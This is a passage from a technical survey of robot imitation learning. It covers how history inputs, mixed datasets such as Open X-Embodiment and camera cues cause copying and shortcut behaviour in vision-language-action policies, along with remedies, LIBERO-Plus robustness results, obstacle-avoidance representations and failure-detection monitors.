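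Further tests on Hopper suggest that the adversary worked as intended. The researchers trained a new network to recover the previous action from the next action and the representation. Its error (in thousandths) was 0.38 with ordinary BC's representation and 5.97 with the adversarially trained one, no better than the 5.00 it got from the next action alone. On held-out recordings, the policy trained with the adversary but no bottleneck had more than ten times BC's error in predicting the expert's next action, yet its return was more than twice BC's and closer to the expert's.

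Unlike de Haan and colleagues' search, the method requires an engineer to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. Wen and colleagues also report that the improvement was not yet significant with image observations.

### Remedies in driving systems

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving car company Waymo use a simpler remedy. Their network receives a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and other road users, along with a trail of dots for the car's own past positions. They warn that a network could learn to rely on the trail, stopping at a stop sign only when the dots show the car already slowing down. A car driven by such a network would never begin to slow down by itself. In half of the training examples, they therefore erase all of the trail except the current position, which forces the network to use its other inputs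 to predict the stop.

The car's own trail can be erased without removing other cars' movements, because those appear in separate images. But the network can still learn to extrapolate from the trail in the half of the examples where it remains.

Wen and colleagues applied a version of this dropout to the earlier observation in their simulated-body tasks. This method scored below ordinary two-observation BC on five of the six tasks. They point out that the cue in these tasks is spread across the whole past observation. Dropping that observation also hides the body's velocity, which the policy needs.

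A driving policy that receives no past images can still leave the car stuck if it receives the car's speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the CARLA driving simulator to act on the current camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". In the recordings used for training, a stationary car nearly always stays at rest on the next step. The policy can therefore learn to link low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble restarting. The researchers call this the inertia problem.

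To address this, Codevilla and colleagues add a second head that predicts the car's speed from the image, using the same encoder as the driving policy. This encourages the encoder to keep visual signs of the right speed, such as a green light, a curve or free space ahead, so the policy depends less on the speedometer. The objective adds information to the representation, whereas the method of Wen and colleagues removes some. The policy can still use the speedometer, however. The encoder could also lower its speed-prediction error by detecting that the car is standing in a queue, which would give the policy a second cue to stay stopped.

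Larger datasets did not solve the general problem. Codevilla and colleagues found that adding demonstrations brought diminishing returns and even worsened performance in unfamiliar environments. They explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so a dataset can grow much faster than its variety. Results also varied considerably with the network's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. If each policy is trained only once, a difference that seems to come from using history could therefore be due to chance.

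### Newer policies can have the opposite fault

In robot manipulation studies from 2025 and 2026, adding history still harmed some policies, especially when demonstrations were few, but did not harm others. The studies did not test driving, so they do not show whether a large driving policy would still copy its own past actions.

Many newer policies are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied a version of Wen and colleagues' copying test to three simulated tasks. The actions of regression policies, which output a single best guess, were still more predictable from the previous action than the expert's were. The actions of diffusion policies given the same long histories were much less predictable than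 the expert's.

The researchers conclude that diffusion policies use the past too little. But a policy whose movements were merely jerky would produce the same result, so the test alone cannot show how much of the past a policy used.

Their remedy, past-token prediction, does almost the opposite of the adversary. The policy has to predict the actions in its history window as well as future ones, which trains it to keep information about past actions. On four physical tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, this policy succeeded 70% of the time on average. A policy without history averaged 15%, and one with history but no past-token prediction was close to zero on three of the four tasks. The policy without history tended to miscount scoops or replace the wrong object, while the one with history alone missed grasps and placed objects inaccurately.

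One of the two remedies reduces a policy's reliance on its last action when the policy repeats itself too much, and the other strengthens the link between actions when that link is too weak. An engineer would need to measure which fault a policy has before choosing between them.

### Histories that no demonstration contains

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also tested diffusion policies on physical tasks that need memory. Its own method selects a few key images from the history. The table gives success rates in per cent.

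| Task | Current observation only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Key images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers for a key | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
| Replacing a mug | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Sorting and restacking a puzzle | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Plain history lowered the success rate on two tasks. The drawer result is weak evidence, because a score of 11.1% could mean one success in nine attempts. The robot's behaviour with the marshmallows is more informative. The policy with plain history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or went back for another grasp after a successful one. It seemed to replay the demonstrations regardless of what the camera showed.

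The researchers attribute this to the demonstrations covering few of the possible histories. If a robot can succeed or fail at each of ten grasps, there are 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, but skilled demonstrators mostly show the one in which every grasp works. After its first failure, the robot has a history that rarely, if ever, appeared in training.

They tested this explanation in a simulated task where the robot enters a seven-digit password and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. They added a representation objective that trained the encoder to predict this number. Accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. An objective that targets the information the policy needs can therefore still produce a representation that works only on histories like the expert's.

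When the policy predicted 50 future actions at once instead of 10, its features gave a more accurate count of the buttons on its own runs, and it succeeded more often. A policy trained to predict 50 actions kept much of this gain even when it executed only 10 before predicting again, so part of the benefit came from the features.

BPP shortens the history. A vision-language model checks the camera about once a second for events such as "the gripper dropped marshmallows into the bowl", and the policy receives only the images of those events plus the current one. Two missed grasps then don't appear in the policy's input, so it again looks much like the input from a demonstration. *DSSP* (2026) lists other selective approaches, including compressing a long history into a representation that changes over time.

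Selection has its own risks. The model sometimes misclassified an empty-handed drop as a successful scoop, and the robot then pressed the "finished" button too early. The model also took three to five seconds to produce an output, which was too slow for some decisions in the mug task.

### How much data a long history needs

On the mug task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that, with enough demonstrations, a policy given plain history matched their method. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, studied this effect in more detail by training close to 200 policies with different history lengths, amounts of data and network designs.

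They found that policies using plain history were less fragile than earlier work suggested. With only half the usual number of demonstrations, longer histories lowered success rates on two of three simulated tasks that don't need memory, but the drop shrank as demonstrations were added. In a version of the marshmallow task, a policy with 92 past observations succeeded at a high rate after training on 100 demonstrations. The robot and setting differed from those used by Sobol Mark and colleagues, so the two results do not directly conflict.

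The best network design kept each past moment separate and let the action network select among them. A transformer design like the one in the 2025 past-token study largely failed, which may partly explain that study's poor results for plain history.

The pattern in Wang and colleagues' driving test also reappeared on one task with 50 demonstrations and a common network design, where longer histories lowered the error on held-out recordings but also lowered success. This comparison used one training run for each history length. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop in success to overfitting followed by distribution shift, and say it is not yet known how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

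A second test measured memory separately from pushing skill. The robot had to push a block to the centre and later return it to the side it came from. With few demonstrations, long-history policies often failed at the pushing. When they did return the block to one side, it was usually the correct one, so they had kept the information about where it started.

Limiting memory can also make a policy less safe. In a similar task with grasping instead of pushing, four past observations were too few to identify the current stage of the task, so policies switched back and forth between movements. The resulting jitter led to collisions and failed grasps. As a remedy, the researchers trained one policy on a mixture of short and long histories. With few demonstrations, this brought long-history policies up to the level of the best short-history ones.

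Results differ on whether freezing the encoder helps. Torne and colleagues (2025) trained it on short histories and then froze it, mainly to save computation, and found no loss of performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing helped on most of their tasks, but not when pushing the block back. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing did substantial harm. The studies used different networks and tasks, so they don't establish a general rule, but the result of comparing history lengths can depend on how the encoder was trained.

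### Memory in a large pretrained policy

The largest of these systems is a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gave it a video encoder for recent images and a written summary for older events. It received six images spaced a second apart in pretraining, and later up to 18 images covering 54 seconds. On dexterous tasks that don't require memory, it matched the company's model without memory, so adding history did not cause the usual drop in performance.

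The researchers credit the variety of the pretraining data, which includes internet videos and robot recordings of differing quality and speed. A version that gained its visual memory only in the final stage of training did much worse on tasks that need memory. This supports pretraining with memory, but it doesn't show whether more uniform data would have led to copying. The company ran the tests itself, and the longest ones had ten trials per policy for each task.

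The written memory had the same coverage problem as image histories. Demonstrators usually pick up a bowl at the first attempt, so a full list of past instructions in the demonstrations rarely contains "pick up bowl" twice in a row. When a robot fails, its list often contains this repetition. A policy that received the full list did much worse than one that received a summary without the failed attempts.

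Keeping failures in the policy's short-term memory was useful. The researchers recorded the robot failing to pick up a chopstick or open a fridge, followed by a person's correction, and trained the policy with the failure still in its history. The policy then changed its approach after a mistake much more effectively than one trained on the same corrections without memory. In these recordings, the right action after a failure differs from the failed action, so repeating the last attempt would raise the training error.

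## Tests of robot policies trained on large mixed datasets

Tests of robot policies trained on large mixed datasets show that combining datasets can create misleading cues that no single laboratory's recordings contained. Many robotics groups combine recordings because, with enough laboratories, no misleading cue should hold in all of them, and the policy should learn what the experts responded to. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, working on a smaller scale, also credited varied pretraining data with keeping memory from harming their VLA.

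Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it on robot recordings, so that a camera image and an instruction such as "put the spoon on the towel" produce motor commands. π0 (pi-zero), a VLA from Physical Intelligence, has a vision-language backbone of about two billion parameters. A separate network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, turns the backbone's representation into a short sequence of actions. Developers hope the policy inherits the backbone's general knowledge, so that it can recognise a whisk even if no robot in the recordings picked one up.

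The recordings often come from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), the largest open collection of its kind, with over a million episodes. Different groups collected its sub-datasets independently, with different robots, rooms and cameras.

### The spoon and the coke can

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on OXE in SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates scenes from two OXE sub-datasets, Bridge and RT-1. They told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in RT-1.

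They then produced a similar failure on a physical arm, using training data they controlled. A tissue bag and a snack bag both lay on the table in every demonstration. In 20 demonstrations, the instruction was to put the tissue bag on a plate, and the images came from the left camera. In another 20, the instruction was to move the snack bag, and the images came from the right camera. After fine-tuning on this data, π0 tended to choose a bag based on which camera the images came from. When it received the left camera's view and an instruction to move the snack bag, it often moved the tissue bag.

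Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning, which means relying on features that are irrelevant to the task but predict the action in the training data. The camera view is a misleading cue like those in the earlier experiments, but it predicts the action only when the two sub-datasets are combined. Within either set of 20 demonstrations, the camera never changes, so it can't correlate with anything.

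### Measuring how scattered the data are

To find out whether OXE has this structure, Xing and colleagues analysed a selection of 27 of its sub-datasets that developers had used to train several well-known policies, including π0. They took the first image of each episode and computed its features with two pretrained encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For two images with feature vectors p and q, scaled to length 1, they defined

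diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖p − q‖²)

where the average covers pairs from the same sub-dataset. Their disparity measure uses the same formula for pairs from different sub-datasets. The number t determines how close two images must be to count as similar.

The diversity comparison used t = 20. At that value, a sub-dataset of identical images scores 1, one with a squared distance of 0.1 between every pair scores about 7, and one with a squared distance of 0.5 scores about 22,000. The main result is that even DROID, a sub-dataset designed to be varied, scores several orders of magnitude lower than common image collections. Because the measure is exponential, a moderate difference in distance can produce a gap of that size.

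The sub-datasets in OXE also hardly overlap. Most show indoor tabletops, so their images are never extremely different, but the images from each sub-dataset form a separate cluster. Only 165 of the 182,158 distinct tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks.

Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, people near the robot changed the background over time while the operators moved from task to task, so the background came to indicate the task. In another, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it created clusters that did not indicate the task.

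### How two harmless datasets produce a cue

Xing and colleagues use information theory to explain how combining datasets creates the correlation. Let u be a factor that matters to the task, such as the object to pick up, and v one that does not, such as the camera's position. Two sub-datasets contribute the same number of examples and share no objects or camera positions. Within each, u and v are independent.

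The entropy H of a factor is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to identify its value. In the combined data, one bit identifies the sub-dataset, and further bits identify the value within it:

H(u) = 1 + ½[H(u₁) + H(u₂)]

H(v) = 1 + ½[H(v₁) + H(v₂)]

The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Here it is exactly 1. The camera position identifies the sub-dataset, which is worth one bit, and reveals nothing more because the factors are independent within each sub-dataset. Let C be the sum of the four entropies H(u₁), H(u₂), H(v₁) and H(v₂). Dividing the mutual information by the average of H(u) and H(v) gives their Proposition 3.1:

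2I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each sub-dataset has one object and one camera position, C is 0 and the result is 1, its maximum. With two equally likely values for each factor, each entropy is 1 bit, C is 4 and the result is 0.5. With eight equally likely values, each entropy is 3 bits, C is 12 and the result is 0.25.

Diversity makes the camera a less useful cue without removing its correlation with the object. The camera reveals one bit in all three cases. When there is one object per sub-dataset, that bit is enough to choose between the two objects. When there are eight per sub-dataset, the policy has to choose among 16, which takes four bits, so the camera supplies only a quarter of the information. The policy has to get the rest from the instruction or the scene, and once it has learned to do that, the camera adds little.

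The other remedy is overlap between the sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on the normalised mutual information that falls to zero when both sub-datasets contain the same objects and camera positions. But this bound fails if the sub-datasets use them with different frequencies. Suppose one laboratory picks up a mug in 90% of its recordings and a plate in the rest, and films 90% from the left regardless of the object. A second laboratory does the same with 10% mugs and 10% left-hand views. The bound is zero, but the actual normalised mutual information is 0.32, and 82% of left-hand views show a mug. Adding a few recordings of each missing combination may therefore not be enough.

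The proposition describes correlations in the data, and the claim that networks exploit them is a further hypothesis. Xing and colleagues also suggest why a policy might follow the camera rather than the instruction. In a linear model that starts with zero weights, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its input varies with the action. If two camera views are ten times as far apart as two instructions, the camera's weight grows ten times as fast. In OXE, instructions from different sub-datasets resemble one another more than the images do. A large VLA is not a linear model, so this is only a plausible explanation.

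### Breaking the link between camera and task

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with 50 demonstrations per task. They used the Spatial suite, in which the arm puts a bowl on a plate from a different starting position in each task. One training set paired some starting positions with one range of camera angles, and the other paired different positions with another range. They then tested with the pairings swapped.

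Xing and colleagues trained a small diffusion policy without language input, a small VLA, and π0. Widening the range of camera angles within each set, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three. In the most extreme conditions, the success rate with swapped pairings was zero. As the data improved, the policies stopped going to the wrong place before they began to succeed at the right task. Adding more bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy. Xing and colleagues attribute this difference to the diffusion policy's lack of instructions.

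More variety can also reduce a policy's success. When the number of camera positions rose from two to ten but each task had its own position, the small VLA's success with swapped pairings fell to zero. Judged only by its number of camera positions, this dataset would have seemed better.

The researchers chose the camera ranges to capture the point where behaviour changed, so the experiments don't show how strong the effect is in OXE itself. A policy may also fail from a new angle without following a shortcut. To distinguish such failures from shortcut-following, people watched videos of the runs and gave each a score of 1 if the robot clearly attempted the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the right task, even if it failed.

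The tests on the physical arm used the same scoring to compare two ways of removing the correlation between camera and bag. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The second used an image-generation model to redraw every training image from the other camera's viewpoint.

| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
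| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With redrawn views | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object gave the better result, although the new demonstrations never showed either bag from the swapped camera. An average score of 0 means every failure was a failed attempt at the right task, which is safer than delivering the wrong bag. Adding the object also increased the amount of training data, and no control had as many extra recordings of the original pairings. The redrawn views required no new demonstrations, so the extra data is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

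A similar remedy cuts the target object out of an image, fills in the background, and pastes in an object from the other sub-dataset. Xing and colleagues tried this with a banana and a watermelon that π0 had seen only from different cameras and on different table surfaces. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25 on the physical arm, and it also fell in SIMPLER, where the original policy had the maximum score of 1. Because their object swapping was fairly crude, they measured only shortcut behaviour in these tests, not task success.

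They have not tried either kind of augmentation on the whole of OXE or identified which cues policies trained on it use. They note that the developers of newer policies such as π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoided OXE and instead collected data by holding some factors fixed and varying others. This fits their account, but these policies differ from older ones in many other ways.

### Seven changes to one benchmark

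High scores on LIBERO are now weak evidence of robustness, because its tests closely resemble the demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced a harder version, also called LIBERO-Plus, in which each test changes one of seven things: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the amount of sensor noise, or the arrangement of objects. Developers usually fine-tune a policy on the original LIBERO demonstrations, then test it on LIBERO-Plus without further training.

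Scores have risen quickly. The table gives success rates in per cent for two VLAs from the 2025 paper, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, and one newer policy, ImageWAM. OpenVLA was trained on OXE, and OpenVLA-OFT is a version of it with an improved fine-tuning method. ImageWAM is a world action model, a policy built on a network that learned to generate images. In *ODE Policy*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ImageWAM with a new action head.

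| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ImageWAM with new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 89.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 68.8 |
| Instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 | 92.0 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 97.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Sensor noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 97.3 |
| Arrangement of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 | 85.1 |
| All | 15.6 | 69.6 | 88.7 |

Policies with similar overall scores can have different weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for another world action model, about two percentage points above π0.5. The model succeeded 96.2% of the time from new starting poses, where ImageWAM was weakest, but according to the paper, the method alone does not solve the problem of viewpoint changes.

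The pretrained network also affects which changes in test conditions a new training method helps with. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared its method with a baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, using two pretrained networks. With Ovis-U1, the robot completed 71 tasks with a changed camera only under the new method and nine only under the baseline. With Wan, the counts were 31 and 28, so the new method's advantage nearly disappeared. The new method helped Wan most when the robot started in a new pose, where the counts were 45 and 10. Each count comes from one run per task, but the difference between the two networks is too large to be mostly noise.

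### Changing the action head does not fix the camera

Jia and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they used the same action head with both small and large networks. Most policies output a list of future positions or movements, but theirs outputs the rate at which the commanded action should change, given the current command and the representation of the scene. The program adds up these changes over time, starting from the previous command, so the motion doesn't jump between one group of actions and the next. The method is named after ordinary differential equations (ODEs), which describe motion this way.

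They compared ODE Policy, a small policy of this kind, with six others on LIBERO. All seven used the same image and text encoders and had roughly the same number of parameters. ODE Policy learned much faster, succeeding in 79.2% of episodes after one pass through the data, compared with at most 43.2% for the others. After 100 passes, it reached 93.8%. On LIBERO-Plus, its early lead disappeared with further training, and they report that "a changed camera defeats all methods".

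The seven policies differed only in their action heads, so their shared failure suggests a problem in what they had in common, including the encoder and the training images. When Jia and colleagues put three kinds of head on ImageWAM, success rates under a changed camera were between 78.7% and 91.1%. The demonstrations again came from the LIBERO suites, so the larger pretrained network probably accounts for most of the improvement. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and size, since ImageWAM has 4.5 billion trainable parameters. The difference among its heads is also uncertain, because Jia and colleagues trained each one only once.

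Nakura and colleagues showed that smaller policies with a frozen encoder and a calibrated depth camera can also handle new viewpoints, so large-scale pretraining is not the only way to deal with a moved camera.

### Which features to predict

A representation objective can also shape the backbone during training. *Ego Guidance* (2026) adds a second network beside the action expert to predict what the camera will record at the end of the planned actions, represented as features from a separate visual encoder. Both networks take input from the backbone but not from each other, so the prediction task can improve the robot's actions only by changing the backbone's representation. The developers remove the prediction network after training.

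This lets the backbone learn from first-person videos of people working with their hands. The videos contain no robot commands, so they train only the prediction network and the backbone. The researchers first trained on both videos and robot recordings, then fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations.

One experiment compared different features as the prediction target, averaging results over three training runs. With features from SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images and text, the policy succeeded in 76.2% of LIBERO-Plus tests. Features from Qwen's visual encoder gave 75.6%, DINOv2 gave 74.9%, and Wan-VAE, whose features are designed for reconstructing images, gave 60.0%. The choice among the top three probably matters little, because SigLIP2 scored 74.3% in a separate experiment with the same objective, a bigger difference than the spread among those three. The gap of about 15 points to Wan-VAE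 is much harder to attribute to chance.

This agrees with the concern that reconstruction rewards an encoder for keeping whatever affects many pixels. DINOv2 was the best target under sensor noise and new object arrangements, while Qwen's encoder was best under new lighting and backgrounds. The prediction network receives a description of the step but not the robot's action, so Rakelly and colleagues' guarantee for forward prediction does not apply.

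The content of the videos mattered too. Adding unfiltered recordings from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, to the robot data made the policy worse. Keeping only clips with a steady camera and visible hands, about a quarter of the footage, made it better than the policy trained on robot data alone. When the researchers added video from another collection, LIBERO-Plus scores rose steadily as the amount increased from zero to 1,500 hours, but scores on ordinary LIBERO, which uses familiar scenes, barely changed.

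The physical tests were less encouraging. Across five two-armed tasks, the policy succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts, compared with 22 for π0.5, which had been trained on more robot data. The researchers then changed the lighting, covered the table with a checked cloth, or put similar objects beside the target.

| Condition | Moving a cucumber, *Ego Guidance* / π0.5 | Handing over a flower, *Ego Guidance* / π0.5 |
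|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 / 9 of 10 | 8 / 9 of 10 |
| Coloured, flashing light | 9 / 7 of 10 | 2 / 5 of 10 |
| Checked tablecloth | 8 / 7 of 10 | 2 / 2 of 10 |
| Similar objects nearby | 5 / 4 of 10 | 0 / 3 of 10 |

In the changed scenes, the new policy succeeded in 26 of 60 attempts and π0.5 in 28. The representation that did well in simulation therefore gave no overall advantage on the robot. Similar objects caused the largest drop for both policies.

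### Whether fine-tuning damages what the backbone learned

Training on robot data teaches the backbone to act but also changes its existing features. The BC loss rewards only features that help predict the recorded actions, so the network may lose its ability to recognise a whisk, for example, if no recording contains one. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) describes this as the policy's features drifting away from general-purpose ones. It adds a training objective that keeps the VLA's visual representation aligned with that of a fixed external encoder.

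The argument depends on the assumptions that strong models of images and language converge towards one shared representation and that a good robot policy should use part of it. This is plausible for recognising objects but less clear for judging the distance between a gripper and a handle, which scene descriptions rarely need to include. Alignment could therefore preserve knowledge about objects such as whisks while making it harder for the encoder to adapt to precise movement.

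A lower success rate in unfamiliar scenes after fine-tuning may come from the action part of the network rather than from damage to the representation. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of three versions of π0.5, which all started from the same pretrained backbone. The table gives the versions' success rates after one pass through the data.

| Action part of π0.5 | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
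|---|---|---|
| Original action expert, pretrained | 88.0% | 69.2% |
| Original action expert, random starting weights | 75.5% | 52.6% |
| ODE head, random starting weights | 96.0% | 71.5% |

Starting the original expert from random weights lowered the LIBERO-Plus score by almost 17 points. The untrained expert may have disturbed the backbone during fine-tuning, or it may have learned the movements less well. The ODE head also started from random weights but did better than both versions of the original expert, so starting the action part from random weights does not always reduce robustness. To determine whether the visual representation deteriorated, researchers would have to test it directly before and after fine-tuning, for example by training a simple classifier to recognise objects from it.

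The two-bag experiment with π0 also shows that a policy can ignore information without permanently losing it. After fine-tuning on demonstrations that showed each bag from only one camera, π0 often ignored the instruction. Adding a third object made it follow instructions for the two original bags again, although no new demonstration paired either bag with the other camera. The pretrained model must have retained the difference between the two instructions or been able to relearn it easily.

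*Ego Guidance* offers some evidence against keeping general data in the final stage of training as a way to prevent drift. A policy trained on the videos and the LIBERO demonstrations together, in a single stage, generalised worse than one trained first on videos and broader robot data and then fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations alone. The two-stage policy also had more varied robot data, so this result doesn't settle the question.

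### Steering a policy without retraining it

In *VLS*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoid further damage by leaving the policy's weights unchanged. They believe training on robot data ties a VLA's spatial reasoning to the scenes in that data, although they did not test this separately. In their view, the policy often has the right skill but needs guidance on when and where to use it.

Their method works with diffusion policies and similar designs such as π0.5:

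1. A vision-language model identifies the objects that matter for the instruction, and other pretrained models locate points on them in three dimensions with a depth camera.
2. The vision-language model divides the task into stages and writes a short program for each one. The program scores a planned movement, for example by how close it brings the gripper to a plate.
3. The policy begins refining several candidate plans at once. At each refinement step, the method adjusts them in the direction that raises the score: ṽ = v + λg. Here v is the change that the policy proposes, g is the gradient of the score with respect to the planned actions, and λ is the strength of the steering.
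4. The method copies high-scoring plans and discards low-scoring ones. The robot then carries out one of the resulting plans.
5. The score after each group of actions determines how strongly to steer the next one and when to move to the next stage.

They tested steering on LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO. One set of tests moves the objects, and the other keeps the scene familiar but gives the robot a different goal. Steering raised the average success of a fine-tuned π0.5 from 23.7% to 36.8%. Success rose from 16% to 45% in the Object suite with moved objects, but only from 41% to 42% in the Spatial suite.

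Liu and colleagues tested steering on a physical arm by replacing a banana from the training tasks with a mug the policy had never seen. The policy scored zero without steering and 40% with it. Picking up the right object counted as half a success, so the 40% could include many runs in which the robot grasped the mug but never put it on the plate. Steering also takes extra computing time at each step, which they name as the method's main limitation.

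This approach does not make the policy's representation more faithful to the expert. The policy may still associate a camera view with the wrong bag, and the score has to outweigh that tendency. The behaviour then depends partly on a program that no demonstrator wrote or approved. If the vision-language model identifies the wrong mug or leaves out a constraint, the steering will make the mistake more likely.

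### What a high score can hide

A policy can do well on LIBERO-Plus, tolerating new lighting and backgrounds, without being able to change its behaviour when someone asks for something else. The version of π0.5 in the *ΔWAM* comparison succeeded in about 86% of LIBERO-Plus tests. In LIBERO-PRO tests with a different goal in a familiar scene, one version of π0.5 that Liu and colleagues tested succeeded in 0.75% of attempts and another in 23%. These versions had different fine-tuning, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

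Another difference is that LIBERO-Plus moves the camera to a new position, while Xing and colleagues moved it to a position that the training data associated with a different task. A policy that relies on the camera's position may only become inaccurate if the position is new, but may competently carry out another task if the position is linked to it. To detect the second failure, testers need to know which features occurred together in training, which is difficult with a collection as large as OXE.

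A success rate counts both poor execution of the right task and competent execution of the wrong one as failures. But a hospital robot that competently carries out the wrong task could bring a patient the wrong drug. That error may also be harder for a failure detector to catch, because the robot's movements look just like those of a successful delivery.

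## Trials of hazard avoidance and failure detection

A state representation can contribute to safety in two ways. It can give the policy the information it needs to choose a safe action, such as how fast a person is walking towards the robot. It can also feed a monitor, a separate program that raises an alarm or takes over when the policy seems about to fail. The policy needs enough information to pick the right action, whereas the monitor needs enough to tell runs that will succeed from runs that will fail, including kinds of failure that no demonstration contains.

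### Encoding the obstacle

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2025), in *GenOSIL*, give the policy an explicit description of the hazard. (The method later took the name RISE.) They assume that the robot can measure an obstacle's position, velocity and radius. An encoder turns these measurements, c, into a representation z, and the policy computes an action from z and the robot's own state s. As in Wen and colleagues' information bottleneck, the policy receives a random draw based on the encoder's mean μ and spread σ for each number in z:

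z = μ + σ · ε

where ε is standard normal noise. Training minimises

‖π(s, z) − a*‖² + β · KL + γ · ‖c − ĉ‖²

Here a* is the expert's action and ĉ is a decoder's reconstruction of the measurements from z. The KL term is the same penalty as in the bottleneck. The weights β and γ start small and grow during training.

The noise and the KL term encourage the encoder to give similar obstacles overlapping representations. During training, the policy receives a slightly different z each time it encounters the same obstacle but must still produce the expert's action, so small changes in z should have little effect on its action. Tayal and colleagues want this smoothness to help with obstacles absent from training. It should also reduce the effect of small errors in measuring the obstacle.

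They tested the method on a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated robot arm. Each had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. The expert was a controller that used the obstacle's exact position and velocity, and it supplied 10,000 demonstrations for the vehicle. Each task had 1,000 test scenarios. The safety rate is the percentage of runs without a collision, and the reach rate is the percentage of runs that reached the goal without a collision.

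GenOSIL scored higher on both measures than BC and a reinforcement learner penalized for collisions. The BC policy collided often, while the reinforcement learner was safer but reached the goal less often. The paper shows the rates only in a bar chart, without percentages, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of a smooth representation, because the BC policy did not receive the obstacle measurements. GenOSIL might have done better only because it had information that BC lacked. A fairer comparison would give BC the raw measurements. In the test on a physical arm, the obstacles were virtual, so the robot did not have to measure a real one.

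### When smoothness hides a difference

Some small differences between obstacles require very different actions. Suppose a person walks towards a delivery robot while drifting slightly to one side. The expert passes on the side opposite the drift and must turn at least 10° to get past. If the policy's steering changes by at most 100° for each metre per second of drift, the drift must change by at least 0.2 m/s before the policy switches from a 10° left turn to a 10° right turn. Within that range, the robot turns too little and hits the person.

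A policy that can change its steering ten times as fast may have a collision range of only 0.02 m/s. But an error of 0.05 m/s in the measured drift can then change its steering by up to 50°, compared with 5° for the smoother policy. The smoother policy is therefore less sensitive to measurement error, but the robot hesitates between two safe actions in a wider range of situations.

The reconstruction term does little to prevent this. If the encoder gives two people the same representation although their drift differs by 0.1 m/s, the decoder can output the midpoint of the two drifts for both, with a squared error of only 0.0025. A half-metre position error adds 0.25, a hundred times as much. The imitation term penalises the merger more strongly, but only if enough demonstrations show the expert turning different ways for nearly identical obstacles. A direct test would concentrate on obstacles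 near the point where the expert changes sides, since randomly chosen scenarios probably include few of them.

### Scoring a policy's internal features

Monitors for imitation policies often use features that the policy has already computed. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a detector that uses the features from a VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into an action. The researchers ran three VLAs on several tasks and labelled each whole run as a success or a failure. They trained a small network to convert the features into a failure score. One version outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step and adds these up over the run. Another uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next.

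The detector is meant to work on tasks that were not in its training data. A plot of the features of π0-FAST, a variant of π0, suggests why this might be possible. Failing runs from different tasks occupied the same region of the plot, and one run moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot.

The table gives results on unseen tasks as ROC-AUC, the percentage of random pairs in which the failed run scores higher than the successful one. Random scores would give 50. The last column shows results for a simpler method that compares the current features with stored features from successful and failed runs.

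| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, running total | SAFE, LSTM | Nearest stored features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 73.5 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 80.4 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.3 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| π0, SIMPLER | 84.8 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
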